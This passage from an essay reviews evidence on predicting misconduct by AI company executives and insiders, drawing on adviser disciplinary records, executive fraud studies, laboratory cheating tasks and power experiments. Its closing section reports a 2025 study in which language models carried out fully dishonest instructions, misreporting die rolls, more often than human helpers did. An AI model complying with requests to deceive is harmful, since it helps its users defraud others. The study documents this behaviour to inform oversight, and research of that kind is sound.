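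The candidate also needs a chance to answer serious allegations. Bills to create a misconduct database for California teachers failed twice in 2026, partly because a union lobbyist warned that it could implicate "innocent teachers based on allegations later determined to be unfounded" (McDede, 2026, *For the Second Time, Lawmakers Failed to Fix California’s Warning System*). But a detailed allegation often reveals who made it. The interviewer should first look for documents they can show the candidate without exposing the witness. If there are none, they should ask the witness for permission to share the allegation. If the witness refuses and nothing else supports the allegation, the board should disregard it. The interviewer must not promise more secrecy than the law allows. The Government of Canada's *Tips for the Reference Checker* tells interviewers to warn referees that applicants can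 ask to see their comments.

This kind of reference is also harder for a patient abuser to prepare for, because the interviewer might ask any former subordinate.

The full procedure would be excessive for most insiders. OPM's *Reference Checking*, guidance from the US government's personnel office, recommends structured telephone calls of about 20 minutes each with at least three contacts, and suggests checking only finalists. An AI company could make these calls for everyone who will have access to the weights, and could choose at least one of the contacts itself. A researcher straight from university may never have managed anyone, so the company would have to ask supervisors and laboratory colleagues how the person handled data and shared credit. For an existing employee, it could ask people from other teams who have worked with the employee and don't depend on the same manager.

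## What past conduct predicts about later misconduct

A regulator's finding doesn't depend on what the candidate's friends think, whereas a referee can forget, flatter or refuse to talk. Researchers can also follow thousands of people to see whether those with one finding later receive another. But they can't assign past misconduct at random, so the people they compare may differ in more than their records.

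### Repeat offending among financial advisers

The best evidence concerns American financial advisers, whose industry keeps unusually complete records. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, publishes each adviser's jobs, qualifications and disciplinary history on its BrokerCheck website. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) uses these records to follow the 1.2 million people registered as advisers between 2005 and 2015. It counts only six of FINRA's 23 kinds of disclosure as misconduct, including final regulatory penalties and customer complaints that ended in a payment, and excludes personal bankruptcies and complaints that failed.

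In an average year, 0.60% of financial advisers received a new misconduct disclosure. Advisers who already had one were about five times as likely as the average adviser to receive another. Egan and colleagues compared advisers at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year, so differences between firms or regions don't explain this.

Repeat misconduct among financial advisers is too common to be explained by bad luck. Among advisers with a record, 27% had at least two disclosures, compared with the 2% that chance alone would produce. Misconduct is also concentrated in about 8% of advisers. By contrast, more than half of American doctors eventually face a malpractice case, although the yearly rate, about 1%, is similar to that of misconduct among advisers.

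A single offence can lead to complaints in several years, which may inflate the risk soon after a first disclosure (11% in the following year). But the risk was still about 4% in the fifth year and 1.5% in the ninth, more than twice the average, and few offences would still be leading to new complaints by then. Two other explanations are harder to rule out. Firms and customers may watch a known offender more closely, and advisers who deal with the public attract more complaints than colleagues who don't.

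Firms often get rid of advisers who commit misconduct, but other firms hire many of them, even though any employer can look up a candidate's record for free. In the year after a misconduct disclosure, 48% of advisers left their firm, compared with 19% of other advisers. Of those who left, 44% found another job in the industry within a year, as did 52% of other leavers. About three-quarters of offenders therefore stayed in the industry. Their new firms tended to already employ more people with misconduct records, and firms that hired many such people were less likely to dismiss anyone for new misconduct.

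### From relative risk to absolute risk

A person with a record can be "five times as likely" to commit misconduct and still be far from certain to reoffend. The table below applies the figures from Egan and colleagues to 10,000 advisers, of whom 7.28% have a record. It uses their estimate that a record raises the risk of new misconduct in a given year by 2.4 percentage points.

| | Advisers with a record | Advisers without one |
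|---|---|---|
| Number | 728 | 9,272 |
| New misconduct this year | 21 | 39 |
| No new misconduct this year | 707 | 9,233 |

About 97% of the advisers with a record have no new disclosure that year. Even if their risk stayed the same for ten years, about three-quarters of them would have no new disclosure in that time. An employer who rejects all 728 therefore mostly rejects people who would have had no further recorded misconduct. Rejecting them would also prevent only about a third of the misconduct, because 39 of the 60 new offenders had clean records.

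A track record still compares well with the tests described earlier. Under the bell-curve assumptions of the worked cases, these counts correspond to a correlation of about 0.4 between an adviser's track record and their underlying risk, the same as for the strong test in those cases. The counts are based on misconduct that other people recorded, whereas many of the best questionnaire results rely on people's own admissions.

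If an engineer has misused an employer's data, a 3% yearly risk of further misconduct could easily justify refusing them access to the weights. Dismissing them or barring them from the whole industry is much harder to justify at the same risk.

### Records that brokers have had deleted

Brokers can ask arbitrators to delete allegations by customers and firms from the public database BrokerCheck, a process called expungement. Supporters of expungement point out that many of these allegations are unverified. Honigsberg and Jacob (2020), in *Deleting Misconduct*, found 6,660 requests between 2007 and 2016, equivalent to about 12% of such allegations. Arbitrators granted 84% of the requests they decided on the merits. One broker applied 39 times and later worked as an investment adviser until the US Securities and Exchange Commission barred him from the industry.

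Brokers who had an allegation expunged behaved differently afterward from brokers who had never faced one, which suggests that arbitrators did not delete only false allegations. Those with no other record were 2.3 percentage points more likely to face a new allegation in a given year, when the average risk was 0.70%. (The paper calls this 3.3 times the average risk, but adding 2.3 to 0.70 gives about 4.3 times.) Six years after an expungement, about 3% had new misconduct, almost the same as among brokers whose earlier misconduct was still public.

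These figures could arise even if arbitrators made no mistakes, because a fair process might delete borderline cases, and brokers with borderline cases may still be riskier than those with none. To separate the effect of expungement from the type of broker who obtains it, Honigsberg and Jacob relied on FINRA's random selection of the list of possible arbitrators. Some arbitrators grant far more requests than others, so luck partly decides which requests succeed. Brokers who succeeded because of a lenient list later had 0.31 more years with an allegation than similar brokers who were refused, mostly because they obtained further expungements.

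Deletion may therefore encourage misconduct as well as hide it. FINRA punishes repeat offenders more severely, but a broker whose record has been deleted is treated as a first-time offender. An AI company that lets an engineer resign quietly after a security violation may have a similar effect, since the engineer learns that the violation had few consequences.

Honigsberg and Jacob also found that many brokerage firms don't ask about expunged allegations on their application forms, and suspect that firms care more about public misconduct than private misconduct. They cite Wynn Resorts, whose human resources department had received allegations of sexual assault against its chief executive for over a decade. He denies the allegations, and left only after they became public. A board assessing its chief executive should therefore look at internal complaints as well as public records.

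### Criminal records from before a career began

BrokerCheck also shows whether advisers had criminal records before they entered the industry. Employers could use this information when hiring candidates who have no professional record yet. *Financial Gatekeepers and Investor Protection* (Law and Mills, 2019) found that advisers with such records later received more customer complaints, and that these complaints were more likely to lead to settlements over $100,000. According to Law's summary, these advisers were over 30% more likely to have later complaints and misconduct.

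This increase is much smaller than the one for past professional misconduct. It would raise an average risk of 0.60% a year to about 0.8%. Employers and FINRA had already screened these advisers, so the data exclude rejected applicants, who may have been riskier. The advisers with records may also have worked for different kinds of firms or customers. FINRA's registration panel has approved some applicants because it considered their offences "youthful indiscretions". At a risk of 0.8%, the panel would usually be right to expect no further trouble in a given year.

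Criminologists have also studied the earlier records of known offenders. Law and Mills cite studies of white-collar criminals in which between 39% and 78% had an earlier arrest or other record. In one of these studies, of 1,090 offenders, 43% had an earlier arrest. Among those who held executive positions or owned significant assets, 28% had an earlier arrest and only 10% had an earlier felony conviction. A check for felony convictions would therefore have missed nine in ten of this group, the offenders most like an AI executive. To judge whether an earlier arrest predicts white-collar crime, we would also need to know how common arrests are among law-abiding people of the same age and sex, many of whom have been arrested too.

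### Executives' legal trouble and spending

Chief executives have no equivalent of BrokerCheck, so researchers have had to find other records of their conduct. For *Executives' "off-the-job" behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk*, Davidson, Dey and Smith (2015) bought background checks on chief executives and chief financial officers and recorded offences such as drunk driving, drug charges, domestic violence and traffic violations, as well as ownership of expensive cars, boats and houses. The main outcome was whether the SEC had named the executive in an enforcement action over fraudulent accounts.

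Executives with a legal record were more likely to commit fraud themselves. *Executives' Off-the-Job Behavior Could Indicate Fraud*, an *Accounting Today* article on a 2011 version of the research, reports that fraud was about 120% more likely at firms whose chief executive had a legal record. If fraud were detected at 1 in 100 firms whose chief executive had no record, it would be detected at about 2 in 100 of the others. Because the checks were expensive, Davidson and colleagues used small samples in which fraudulent firms were far more common than in the economy as a whole, so the samples don't show the actual risk.

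An executive's legal record was not related to fraud by other people in the firm. This suggests that the record reflects something about the executive, which Davidson and colleagues interpret as disregard for the law and poor self-control. They acknowledge that regulators may be better at catching some kinds of executive than others, and that badly run firms may attract executives with records, but their results held up under several tests for these confounds.

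By contrast, executives who owned luxury goods were no more likely to commit fraud themselves, but other insiders at their firms were, and the firms' accounts contained more errors. Both problems grew the longer the chief executive stayed. Davidson and colleagues think frugal executives keep tighter control. If so, spending is some evidence of how well an executive supervises others, but very little evidence of honesty. It would be even weaker evidence about the founder of a successful AI company, who can afford a large house without being extravagant.

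### Backdated stock options

*Suspect CEOs, unethical culture, and corporate misbehavior* (Biggerstaff, Cicero and Puckett, 2015) uses backdated stock options to identify dishonest chief executives. Executives often receive stock options, which let them buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. An executive who secretly backdates the grant to a day when the share price was lower gets a hidden gain at the shareholders' expense. The paper treats chief executives as suspect if at least 30% of their option grants and exercises between 1992 and 2009 had probably been backdated. 249 people met this threshold, and enforcement actions and settlements added another 12.

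Firms led by executives involved in backdating were more likely than others to overstate their earnings fraudulently. They were also almost 15% more likely than similar firms to match or narrowly beat analysts' earnings forecasts, which can be a sign of manipulated accounts. Backdating is an abuse of the executive's own office, unlike drunk driving, so it is closer to the misconduct a board would want to predict.

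But a problem at the firm, such as a weak board or a careless auditor, can also lead to both backdating and fraudulent accounts. The timing of outside appointments helps to separate the executive's influence from the firm's. Biggerstaff and colleagues found that the misconduct was concentrated at firms that had hired a suspect chief executive from outside, and that it increased after they arrived. Either dishonest candidates are good at getting hired by boards that don't know them, or outsiders have more freedom to change a firm. In both cases, the board has reason to investigate an outside candidate's past more thoroughly.

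Misconduct also depends on circumstances. *Do Good Times Breed Cheats?* (2016) examined the stock option records of American chief executives from 1996 to 2005 and found more backdating when the economy was doing well. Some of the executives suspected of backdating might have behaved better in a weaker economy. Frontier AI companies have been growing very fast, so if prosperity encourages cheating, a good record from an executive's earlier, more modest career may make them seem more trustworthy than they are now.

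### Marital infidelity and professional misconduct

In 2015 hackers published the user data of Ashley Madison, a dating website for married people seeking affairs. Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2019), in *Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings*, used names and credit card billing addresses to match its paying customers to professionals. They compared people accused or found guilty of misconduct with others of similar age and, depending on the group, similar experience, workplace or location.

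| Group | Paying users among those with misconduct | Paying users in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago police officers | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Financial advisers | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| Defendants in SEC lawsuits, compared with financial advisers | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| Defendants in SEC lawsuits, compared with chief executives and chief financial officers | 4.0% | 1.8% |

In the fourth setting, Griffin and colleagues found 95 paying users among 2,654 chief executives and 2,797 chief financial officers of public companies. In an average year, 5.6% of companies were involved in a securities class action or had to correct their accounts. The risk was 5.6 percentage points higher at companies where one of the two top executives was a user. That roughly doubled it to about 11%, but most of these companies still had neither problem in a given year. Many class actions end without anyone proving misconduct,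 so this outcome is weaker evidence of misconduct than the SEC findings that Davidson and colleagues used.

A local or company culture that tolerates cheating might explain both the affairs and the infractions. If company culture were the cause, companies with infractions should also have had more users of the website among their other senior executives, but Griffin and colleagues found that they didn't. Controlling for how common use of the website was in the surrounding county also made almost no difference to the results. The researchers could not fully rule out that misbehaving companies choose executives who cheat.

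The study bears on an old dispute in psychology about whether honesty is a stable trait or depends on the situation. A doubling of risk across such different jobs is evidence that honesty is partly stable, which gives some support for using small dishonesty to predict large dishonesty. But paying to use the website was a poor way to identify offenders, because about 97% of the advisers with misconduct had never done so. Most people who have affairs don't use such a website, so the results may not apply to infidelity in general.

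### Signatures, photographs and speech

Chief executives rarely fill in personality questionnaires for researchers, so some studies infer narcissism from public information about them. *It's All about Me* (Chatterjee and Hambrick, 2007) studied 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies. Its measure of narcissism combined the prominence of the executive's photograph in the annual report, mentions in press releases, the use of "I" and "me" in interviews, and pay relative to the second-highest earner. Executives who scored higher made more and larger acquisitions, and their companies' results swung more widely but were neither better nor worse on average. These findings suggest that higher-scoring executives were bolder, but don't show whether they were less honest.

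Studies of signatures examine outcomes closer to misconduct. *CFO Narcissism and Financial Reporting Quality* (Ham, Lang and colleagues, 2017) measured chief financial officers' signatures on notarised documents. Officers with larger signatures worked at companies with more earnings management, weaker internal controls and more corrections to their accounts. The pattern also appeared when a company changed its chief financial officer, so permanent differences between companies are a less likely explanation.

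There is some support for using signature size as a proxy for narcissism. In an experiment by Ham and colleagues, people with larger signatures were more narcissistic and more inclined to misreport. But signature size also depends on habit, handwriting and the space on the form. Photographs are a worse proxy because a designer or the communications department may choose them, and the pay gap may reflect an executive's power over the board rather than narcissism.

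The evidence is clearest against judging people by their speech. The idea that narcissists say "I" more often rests largely on a 1988 study of 48 students. *Narcissism and the Use of Personal Pronouns Revisited* (Carey, Brucks and colleagues, 2015) tested this on more than 4,800 people and found a correlation of about 0.02. An assessor who counts how often an AI executive says "I" in interviews would therefore learn almost nothing about the executive's narcissism.

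Even with a good proxy, inferring dishonesty from a signature takes two steps, from the signature to narcissism and from narcissism to dishonesty. If the correlation at each step were 0.3 and signatures were related to dishonesty only through narcissism, the correlation between signature and dishonesty would be 0.09. That may be enough to detect a pattern across hundreds of companies, but it is too weak for a board to use in judging a candidate.

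### Fraud that nobody detects

Most fraud probably never enters any record. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimated the hidden share from the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, and their accounts received closer scrutiny than usual. More frauds came to light at these companies than at others. If Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, the difference shows how much fraud normally escapes notice. The paper concluded that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times, and that about 10% of large public companies are committing securities fraud in any given year.

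The estimate would be too high if Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies, and too low if the extra scrutiny still missed some frauds. If it is right, a clean record is much less reassuring. For example, if 10% of companies are committing fraud and a third of those are caught, finding no fraud at a company lowers its estimated risk only from 10% to about 7%.

Undetected fraud also weakens the studies of executives. Suppose that executives with and without a police record commit fraud equally often, but investigators catch two-thirds of the frauds by those with a record and only a third of the rest, because a record attracts attention. Executives with a record would then appear twice as likely to commit fraud. Davidson and colleagues and Griffin and colleagues found effects close to that size, though there is no evidence that detection rates differ by so much.

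Few people caught defrauding their employers have an earlier fraud conviction. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, regularly surveys its members about frauds they have investigated inside organisations. In its 2022 *Report to the Nations*, only 6% of perpetrators had such a conviction. The share of white-collar criminals with earlier arrests is far higher, partly because an arrest for anything is much more common than a fraud conviction. Employers may also have turned away most applicants with fraud convictions. Either way, a company that relies on a criminal record check will let through nearly everyone who later defrauds it.

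### Records of AI executives and insiders

The strongest predictor of later misconduct in this research is earlier misconduct in the same line of work, recorded by someone other than the offender. Frontier AI has no register of such misconduct, so a board assessing an executive would have to put together a track record from other sources.

| Record | What it could show about an executive | Why it is incomplete |
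|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Sworn testimony and internal messages about a disputed event | Settlements and private arbitration end many cases without a finding, and wealthy companies attract weak claims |
| Regulatory findings | Conduct that an official body has investigated and established | Most frontier AI companies are young, and regulators investigate only matters within their powers |
| Public promises | Whether later actions matched a dated statement | Wording is often vague, and the promise may be the company's rather than the executive's |
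| Treatment of dissent | What happened to people who objected while the executive had power over them | Most complaints stay inside the company, and former staff may have signed agreements not to speak |

Lawsuits over disputes at AI companies have already made some executives' testimony and private messages public. These records are useful because they predate the assessment and let an assessor compare what an executive told different people. But lawyers choose which messages to show a court, so the board should ask for the surrounding correspondence too.

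An executive's record on past promises is the most direct evidence of whether they keep commitments, but only if the assessor counts fairly. Because critics and supporters remember promises selectively, an assessor should first list every dated promise that the executive made or had the power to keep, and decide what would count as keeping each one, before checking what happened. Someone who broke 5 promises out of 50 has a better record than someone who broke 1 out of 4, although a search of the news might suggest the opposite. Promises that required a sacrifice to keep should count for more. The assessor should also consider whether an executive who changed course told the people relying on the promise.

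Nobody has yet controlled a model far more capable than today's, so no one's past conduct shows how they would behave in that position. Many founders have also spent most of their careers running a company, with no superior to document problems. Complaints from former subordinates may be the nearest substitute for such records.

A researcher who joins an AI company straight from university may have no criminal, financial or employment history worth checking, and a blank record reflects a lack of opportunity for misconduct as much as good character. For experienced engineers, the most relevant records are their former employers' access logs and security investigations, which companies rarely share.

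Disciplinary records also get lost when people change fields. In *Regulatory leakage among financial advisors*, Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2025) studied people who left FINRA's supervision but kept working in finance under another regulator. Among people with disciplinary records, those who left were more likely to break the rules again than brokers who stayed, according to *Investors beware*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. People with something to hide may seek out employers who can't see their records, or weaker supervision may give them more chances to break the rules. AI companies recruit from universities, finance and other countries, so some of their applicants are likely to have records that didn't follow them.

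### Privacy and the unfairness of judging private life

Griffin and colleagues argue that using hacked data was ethical because the data were already public and journalists had used them too. That may be a fair defence of research that reports only averages. But an employer who searched the same data for a candidate's name would be making a decision about one person from stolen information that the candidate had expected to stay private and might have no good way to dispute. Some profiles may also be fake, as Griffin and colleagues note.

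The evidence doesn't strongly support such searches. Among advisers with no earlier misconduct, paying users of the website had about three times the odds of offending. But the risk for advisers without a record is only about 0.4% a year, so even at three times that risk, almost 99% of users would not offend in a given year. Past professional misconduct is a better predictor, and checking for it is less intrusive. An employer who ignores affairs, spending and signatures therefore loses little information.

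Collecting private information can also create a security risk. A file on the affairs and debts of everyone with access to a frontier model would help a foreign intelligence service find someone to blackmail. A company that decides it must ask about such things should keep as little of the information as possible and store it separately from ordinary personnel files.

Criminal records raise a different question of fairness, because an arrest depends partly on where the police patrol and whom they stop. Under US guidance, as Law and Mills describe it, employers should use criminal records in hiring only when the records are related to the job and the business needs them. A conviction for selling a former employer's data would meet that standard for an engineer with access to weights, but a teenage drug offence normally would not. An old offence should also count for much less than a recent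 one, because among the financial advisers the risk of new misconduct fell from 11% in the year after a disclosure to 1.5% in the ninth year.

Executives can reasonably expect less privacy than engineers about how they have used power, because the public bears the consequences of their decisions. Lawsuits over their business conduct, their public promises and their treatment of staff are fair to examine, but consensual affairs and hobbies are not. Violence and the harassment of subordinates are also fair to examine, even when they happen outside the office, because they are abuses of power over another person.

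## Experiments on temptation and power

A clean record may only mean that a person never had the chance to do wrong. Some experiments therefore give every participant the same chance, usually to gain a small sum of money by lying. Others give some participants power over other people's pay and record how they use it. In both cases, researchers observe behavior rather than relying on self-descriptions, which personality questionnaires use.

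### How a cheating task works

In the usual task, a person rolls a die or tosses a coin in private and reports the result, and some results pay more than others. Cohn and Maréchal (2015), in *Laboratory Measure of Cheating Predicts School Misconduct*, gave 162 Swiss pupils aged 12 to 20 an envelope of ten coins, each worth half a franc. The pupils tossed the coins behind a partition and kept each coin they reported as heads. The ten coins together were worth about half a week's pocket money.

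Honest pupils would have kept half the coins on average, but these pupils kept 62.8%. If pupils kept the coin whatever the result on a share *m* of tosses, and kept half the coins on the rest by reporting honestly, the share they kept is *m* + (1 − *m*)/2, so *m* is about 26%.

Luck can't explain the whole group's result, because an honest group making 1,620 tosses would almost always keep between 47% and 53% of the coins. But one pupil's result could easily be luck, since an honest person gets seven or more heads in ten tosses 17% of the time. An assessor who accused everyone claiming at least eight would accuse about 55 of every 1,000 honest people, and would miss a cheat who tossed three heads and claimed six. Only a claim of all ten is strong evidence against an individual, because an honest person would toss ten heads about once in 1,000 attempts.

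Repeating the task gives a better measure of each person. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2014) asked 669 Indian university students and 165 government nurses to roll a die 42 times and report the results. Higher numbers earned the students more cash and the nurses more sweets. An honest person's total averages 147 points and reaches 173 about once in 100 attempts, but 34% of the students and 9% of the nurses reported at least 173. Moderate cheating still goes unnoticed, because someone who reports six ordinary rolls as sixes gains about 15 points, and about one honest person in ten scores that far above average by luck.

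*Individual cheating in the lab* (Albertazzi, 2021) describes a way to identify each liar. The 249 participants had five seconds to mentally choose a colour from a list of 60. They then saw three short lists and could claim £1, £3 or £5 by saying which one contained their colour. None of the 60 colours appeared on the short lists, so everyone who claimed money was lying. 59% claimed money, and only about 6% gave answers suggesting they had noticed the trick. An employer could not use such a task for long, because candidates would soon warn one another.

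### Whether cheats in the laboratory cheat elsewhere

Cohn and Maréchal asked teachers how often each pupil disrupted lessons, skipped homework or missed school. Pupils who took all ten coins scored about half a standard deviation worse on a combined measure of the three than pupils who took five. In the raw data, the link with missing school alone was not statistically significant.

Dai, Galeotti and Villeval (2016), in *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field*, studied fare dodging, which is closer to theft. They recruited passengers without a monthly pass as they got off trams and buses in Lyon, and told them to keep their used ticket to exchange for a new one. Of 244 passengers, 102 had no valid ticket to exchange. Each passenger privately rolled a die with three colours worth €0, €3 and €5. The €5 colour should come up a third of the time, but 46% of passengers with a ticket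 and 64% of those without one reported it. The groups clearly differed, but one passenger's report is weak evidence of whether they had a ticket, since half of those who reported the €5 colour had none, compared with 42% of all passengers.

In another test, reported in *Do cheaters in the lab also cheat in the field?*, Potters and Stoop (2016) paid participants by bank transfer and deliberately overpaid some of them. Cheating in the laboratory correlated at 0.31 with keeping quiet about the extra money. According to a reader's notes on the paper, the overpayments went to 50 people, the 25 highest and 25 lowest scorers among 102. Leaving out the middle scorers exaggerates the correlation, which would be about 0.23 for the whole group if the scores followed a bell curve. The 0.31 is also imprecise, because with 50 people its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.54.

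Hanna and Wang's study used the outcome most like misconduct at work, which was nurses' absence while drawing a salary. Researchers had recorded absences during unannounced visits to the nurses' health centres over about two years. Nurses with above-median dice totals were 7.5 percentage points more likely to be absent at a given visit. Their totals were unrelated to the attendance of the doctor at the same centre, so badly run centres are less likely to explain the link. Survey questions about bribery and getting ahead didn't predict absence.

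Albertazzi's results were less encouraging. A few days after the experiment, participants collected their pay by writing down what they had earned, and could claim up to £26. People who had lied about their colour were no more likely than others to claim too much. The correlation was 0.04 when participants left the form in a locker and 0.08 when they handed it to the experimenter. Each group had only a little over 100 people, so a true correlation of about 0.2 remains possible.

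The table puts these results on a common scale. The figures for the pupils, passengers and nurses are rough conversions from the published results.

| Study | People | Conduct outside the task | Correlation with cheating in the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohn and Maréchal | 162 pupils | Teachers' ratings of misbehaviour | about 0.20 |
| Dai and colleagues | 244 passengers | Travelling without a ticket | about 0.18 |
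| Potters and Stoop | 50 overpaid participants | Keeping the overpayment | 0.31, or about 0.23 in the whole group |
| Hanna and Wang | 165 nurses | Absence at a single visit | about 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Albertazzi | 226 participants | Claiming too much pay | 0.04 and 0.08 |

Two studies of other groups also found a link between cheating in experiments and behaviour outside them. *External validity of a laboratory measure of cheating* (2020) reports that cheating among 303 young people in Czech juvenile detention centres correlated with both their recorded offences and their current misbehaviour. *Behavior in cheating paradigms is linked to overall approval rates of crowdworkers* (Schild, Lilleholt and Zettler, 2021) reports that cheating among people doing small online jobs was linked to how often clients approved their work.

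Cheating tasks therefore seem to predict petty misconduct about as well as the weak test in the earlier worked cases, which had a validity of 0.15. They would probably do worse in hiring, because these participants weren't trying to get a job, while a candidate at an AI company would guess the purpose of a private die roll and report an unremarkable total. The stakes are also tiny, and an executive who wouldn't lie for five euros might still lie to keep control of a company.

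Dai and colleagues saw some people adjust to being watched. Their participants also played a game about buying tickets for an imaginary bus, and the experimenters could see each decision afterwards. Some of the passengers without a ticket said that they never dodged fares. In the private die task, 64% of this group reported the best colour, the same rate as passengers who admitted to dodging. In the bus game, they dodged only 23% of fares, compared with 55% for those who admitted it. The group had only 33 people, but they behaved as one would expect of people who care more about seeming honest than about being honest.

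### Consistency across situations

Psychologists have argued since the 1920s about whether honesty depends on the person or the situation. In *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in classrooms, at home, in games and at parties. Many children who cheated in one setting were honest in another, and the average correlation between any two tests was only a little over 0.2. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was mostly a set of habits tied to particular situations. Dai and colleagues note that later researchers, such as Burton in 1963, argued for a more general tendency.

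A low correlation between single acts is compatible with a general tendency, because each act also depends on mood, luck and how tempting the occasion is. These influences partly cancel out when researchers average over many acts. Suppose that every pair of temptations correlates at 0.23. The average of *k* acts then correlates with the average of another *k* acts at:

0.23*k* / (1 + 0.23(*k* − 1))

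For ten acts this gives a correlation of 0.75, so a child's average over ten temptations would predict their average over the next ten well. But the same ten acts would correlate with a single future act at only about 0.42, and adding more past acts could not raise that above 0.48.

This makes it hard to predict whether an insider will steal a model's weights, which they need to do only once, and easier to predict how candidly an executive will deal with a board over several years. Both figures also apply only if future temptations resemble past ones as much as past ones resemble each other, which is doubtful when an executive gains a new kind of power.

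Averaging measures of a person's behavior works best across different situations. Having someone roll a die 42 times reduces the effect of luck, but it repeats one temptation, and the person may have unusually strong scruples about dice, or none. Former colleagues have seen a candidate in hundreds of different situations, which is a reason to give their reports more weight than a staged temptation, even though the latter is easier to score.

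The situation also has a large effect on how honestly people behave. Among Albertazzi's participants, 19% claimed too much pay when they left the form in a locker, but only 5% did when they had to hand it to someone. Dai and colleagues recruited 35 more passengers who had just paid a fine for fare dodging. Only 43% of them reported the best colour, about the same as passengers with a ticket. The fine may have made them more careful, or people who pay their fines may be more honest than other fare dodgers. An AI company may therefore prevent more misconduct by requiring a second person to be present when anyone copies weights than by testing its staff with dice.

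### Fabricated data and selective publication

Some research on honesty has itself been fraudulent. A 2012 paper in *PNAS* reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top. The journal retracted it in 2021, after outside researchers showed that the data from one of its experiments were fabricated. A larger replication had already failed to find the effect. In 2025 Harvard revoked the tenure of one of the paper's authors after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct, which she denies.

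The comparisons between laboratory and field come from other researchers working separately in several countries, so a single fabricated data set couldn't account for them. Dai and colleagues also repeated their study with 105 students, testing whether the students reported an overpayment, and again found a link. Selective publication is a more likely problem. *The truth about lies* (2019), a meta-analysis of 565 experiments, found substantial evidence of it for almost all measures of dishonest behaviour. If journals have also preferred studies in which laboratory behaviour predicts real conduct, the true correlations are lower than those in the table.

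### What happens when people get power

A corrupt leader is poor evidence that power corrupts, because dishonest people may be more eager for power. Among Hanna and Wang's students, those with above-median dice totals were 6.3 percentage points more likely to want a government job, in a country where such jobs can offer chances to take bribes. Dai and colleagues mention a Danish study that found the opposite, so the jobs that attract dishonest people may differ between countries.

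Researchers can separate the two explanations by choosing who gets power. Many earlier experiments only asked people to imagine or remember being powerful. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) point out in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* that this is different from having power, and that participants may guess what the researchers want to see. In their experiments, leaders decided how much real money they and their followers would receive. A leader could take extra, but every 5 units the leader gained cost the followers 6 in total.

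In Bendahan and colleagues' first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders with more followers behaved more corruptly, as did leaders with more options to choose from. The second experiment, with 240 participants, followed leaders over repeated decisions, and these leaders knew what participants had agreed a responsible leader should do. The researchers also measured the leaders' testosterone and their honesty, using the HEXACO personality model for the latter.

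The researchers expected honest leaders to resist the effects of power. Leaders who were more honest made fewer selfish decisions at the start, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Corruption was highest among leaders with both high power and high testosterone.

These experiments gave people control over a few others' pay for a short time, and no participant's career depended on the outcome. The testosterone result also depends on a combination of two factors, which is hard to establish with 240 people. It needs a preregistered replication, in which another team publishes its analysis plan before collecting data. Even if the result is replicated, a board should not test candidates' hormones, not least because men have far more testosterone than women.

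### Whether power changes people or frees them

One view is that power changes people, for example by making them feel more entitled or less aware of how others feel. Another is that power removes constraints, so people do what they always wanted to do. Bendahan and colleagues cite some support for the second view from a 2012 study, in which people who saw being moral as a weaker part of their identity were more prone to selfish behaviour when they had power.

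Their own result for honesty fits the second view less well, because if power simply freed dishonest people to act on their wishes, it should have had less effect on honest ones. The two views can be combined, since power may change some people more than others. Mead (2018) observes that not everyone misuses power, and proposes that gaining it increases narcissism most in people with high testosterone.

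Bendahan and colleagues describe the leader's choice with a simple model. If *x* is how much the leader takes, the leader's satisfaction is:

*L* + *lx* − *c*(*p*) × max(*x* − *n*, 0)

*L* is the leader's starting money, *l* is the gain from each unit taken, and *n* is the most that others consider acceptable to take. Each unit taken beyond that limit causes the leader discomfort *c*(*p*), which by assumption falls as the leader's power *p* rises. A leader breaks the norm only when the gain *l* is greater than the discomfort *c*(*p*).

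In the model, good conduct before an appointment can be misleading. Suppose that each unit is worth 5 to each of two managers, and that the discomfort of breaking the norm is 12 for one and 8 for the other. Neither takes any money. If a promotion halves their discomfort, to 6 and 4, the second manager starts taking money and the first doesn't. Before the promotion, a test with the same small temptation would have given them identical scores, while a temptation worth 10 would have told them apart. But an assessor can't easily offer a future chief executive anything comparable to control of an AI company.

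### What a test before the appointment can predict

If power makes everyone somewhat less trustworthy but leaves their ranking unchanged, a test given beforehand still identifies the riskier candidates, but a pass is much less reassuring. In the earlier executive example, a test with a validity of 0.40 reduced the risk of abuse from 10% to about 7%. If power raises the share who would abuse it to 30%, the same test leaves a risk of about 25% among those who pass.

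If power also changes how people rank by risk, the test becomes less valid. Suppose that people's risk before and after gaining power correlates at 0.5, and that the test is related to later risk only through earlier risk. A validity of 0.40 before the appointment then falls to 0.20 after it. Nobody has measured this correlation for executives, and people who behave well to gain power would lower it further.

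A board could learn more by assessing executives again after they take office, when it can ask the people who now work under them. It could also give a new executive authority in stages, and check how they used it at each stage before granting more. Founders of AI companies have often had most of their authority from the start, but their power grows as the models improve, so later checks would make sense for them too.

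### Dishonesty through AI

People can also distance themselves from a lie by getting someone or something else to tell it. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis and colleagues compared people who reported die rolls themselves with people who had an AI system report them. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. In one version of the task, people set the system's goal on a scale from accuracy to profit, which let them profit from false reports without telling the system to lie. Only 12% to 16% of them were honest.

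The researchers also had people write instructions for language models and for human helpers. People didn't always ask the models to cheat more than they asked the humans. But the models were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions usually reduced the models' compliance but didn't eliminate it. The models in the study are several generations old, and current ones may refuse more often.

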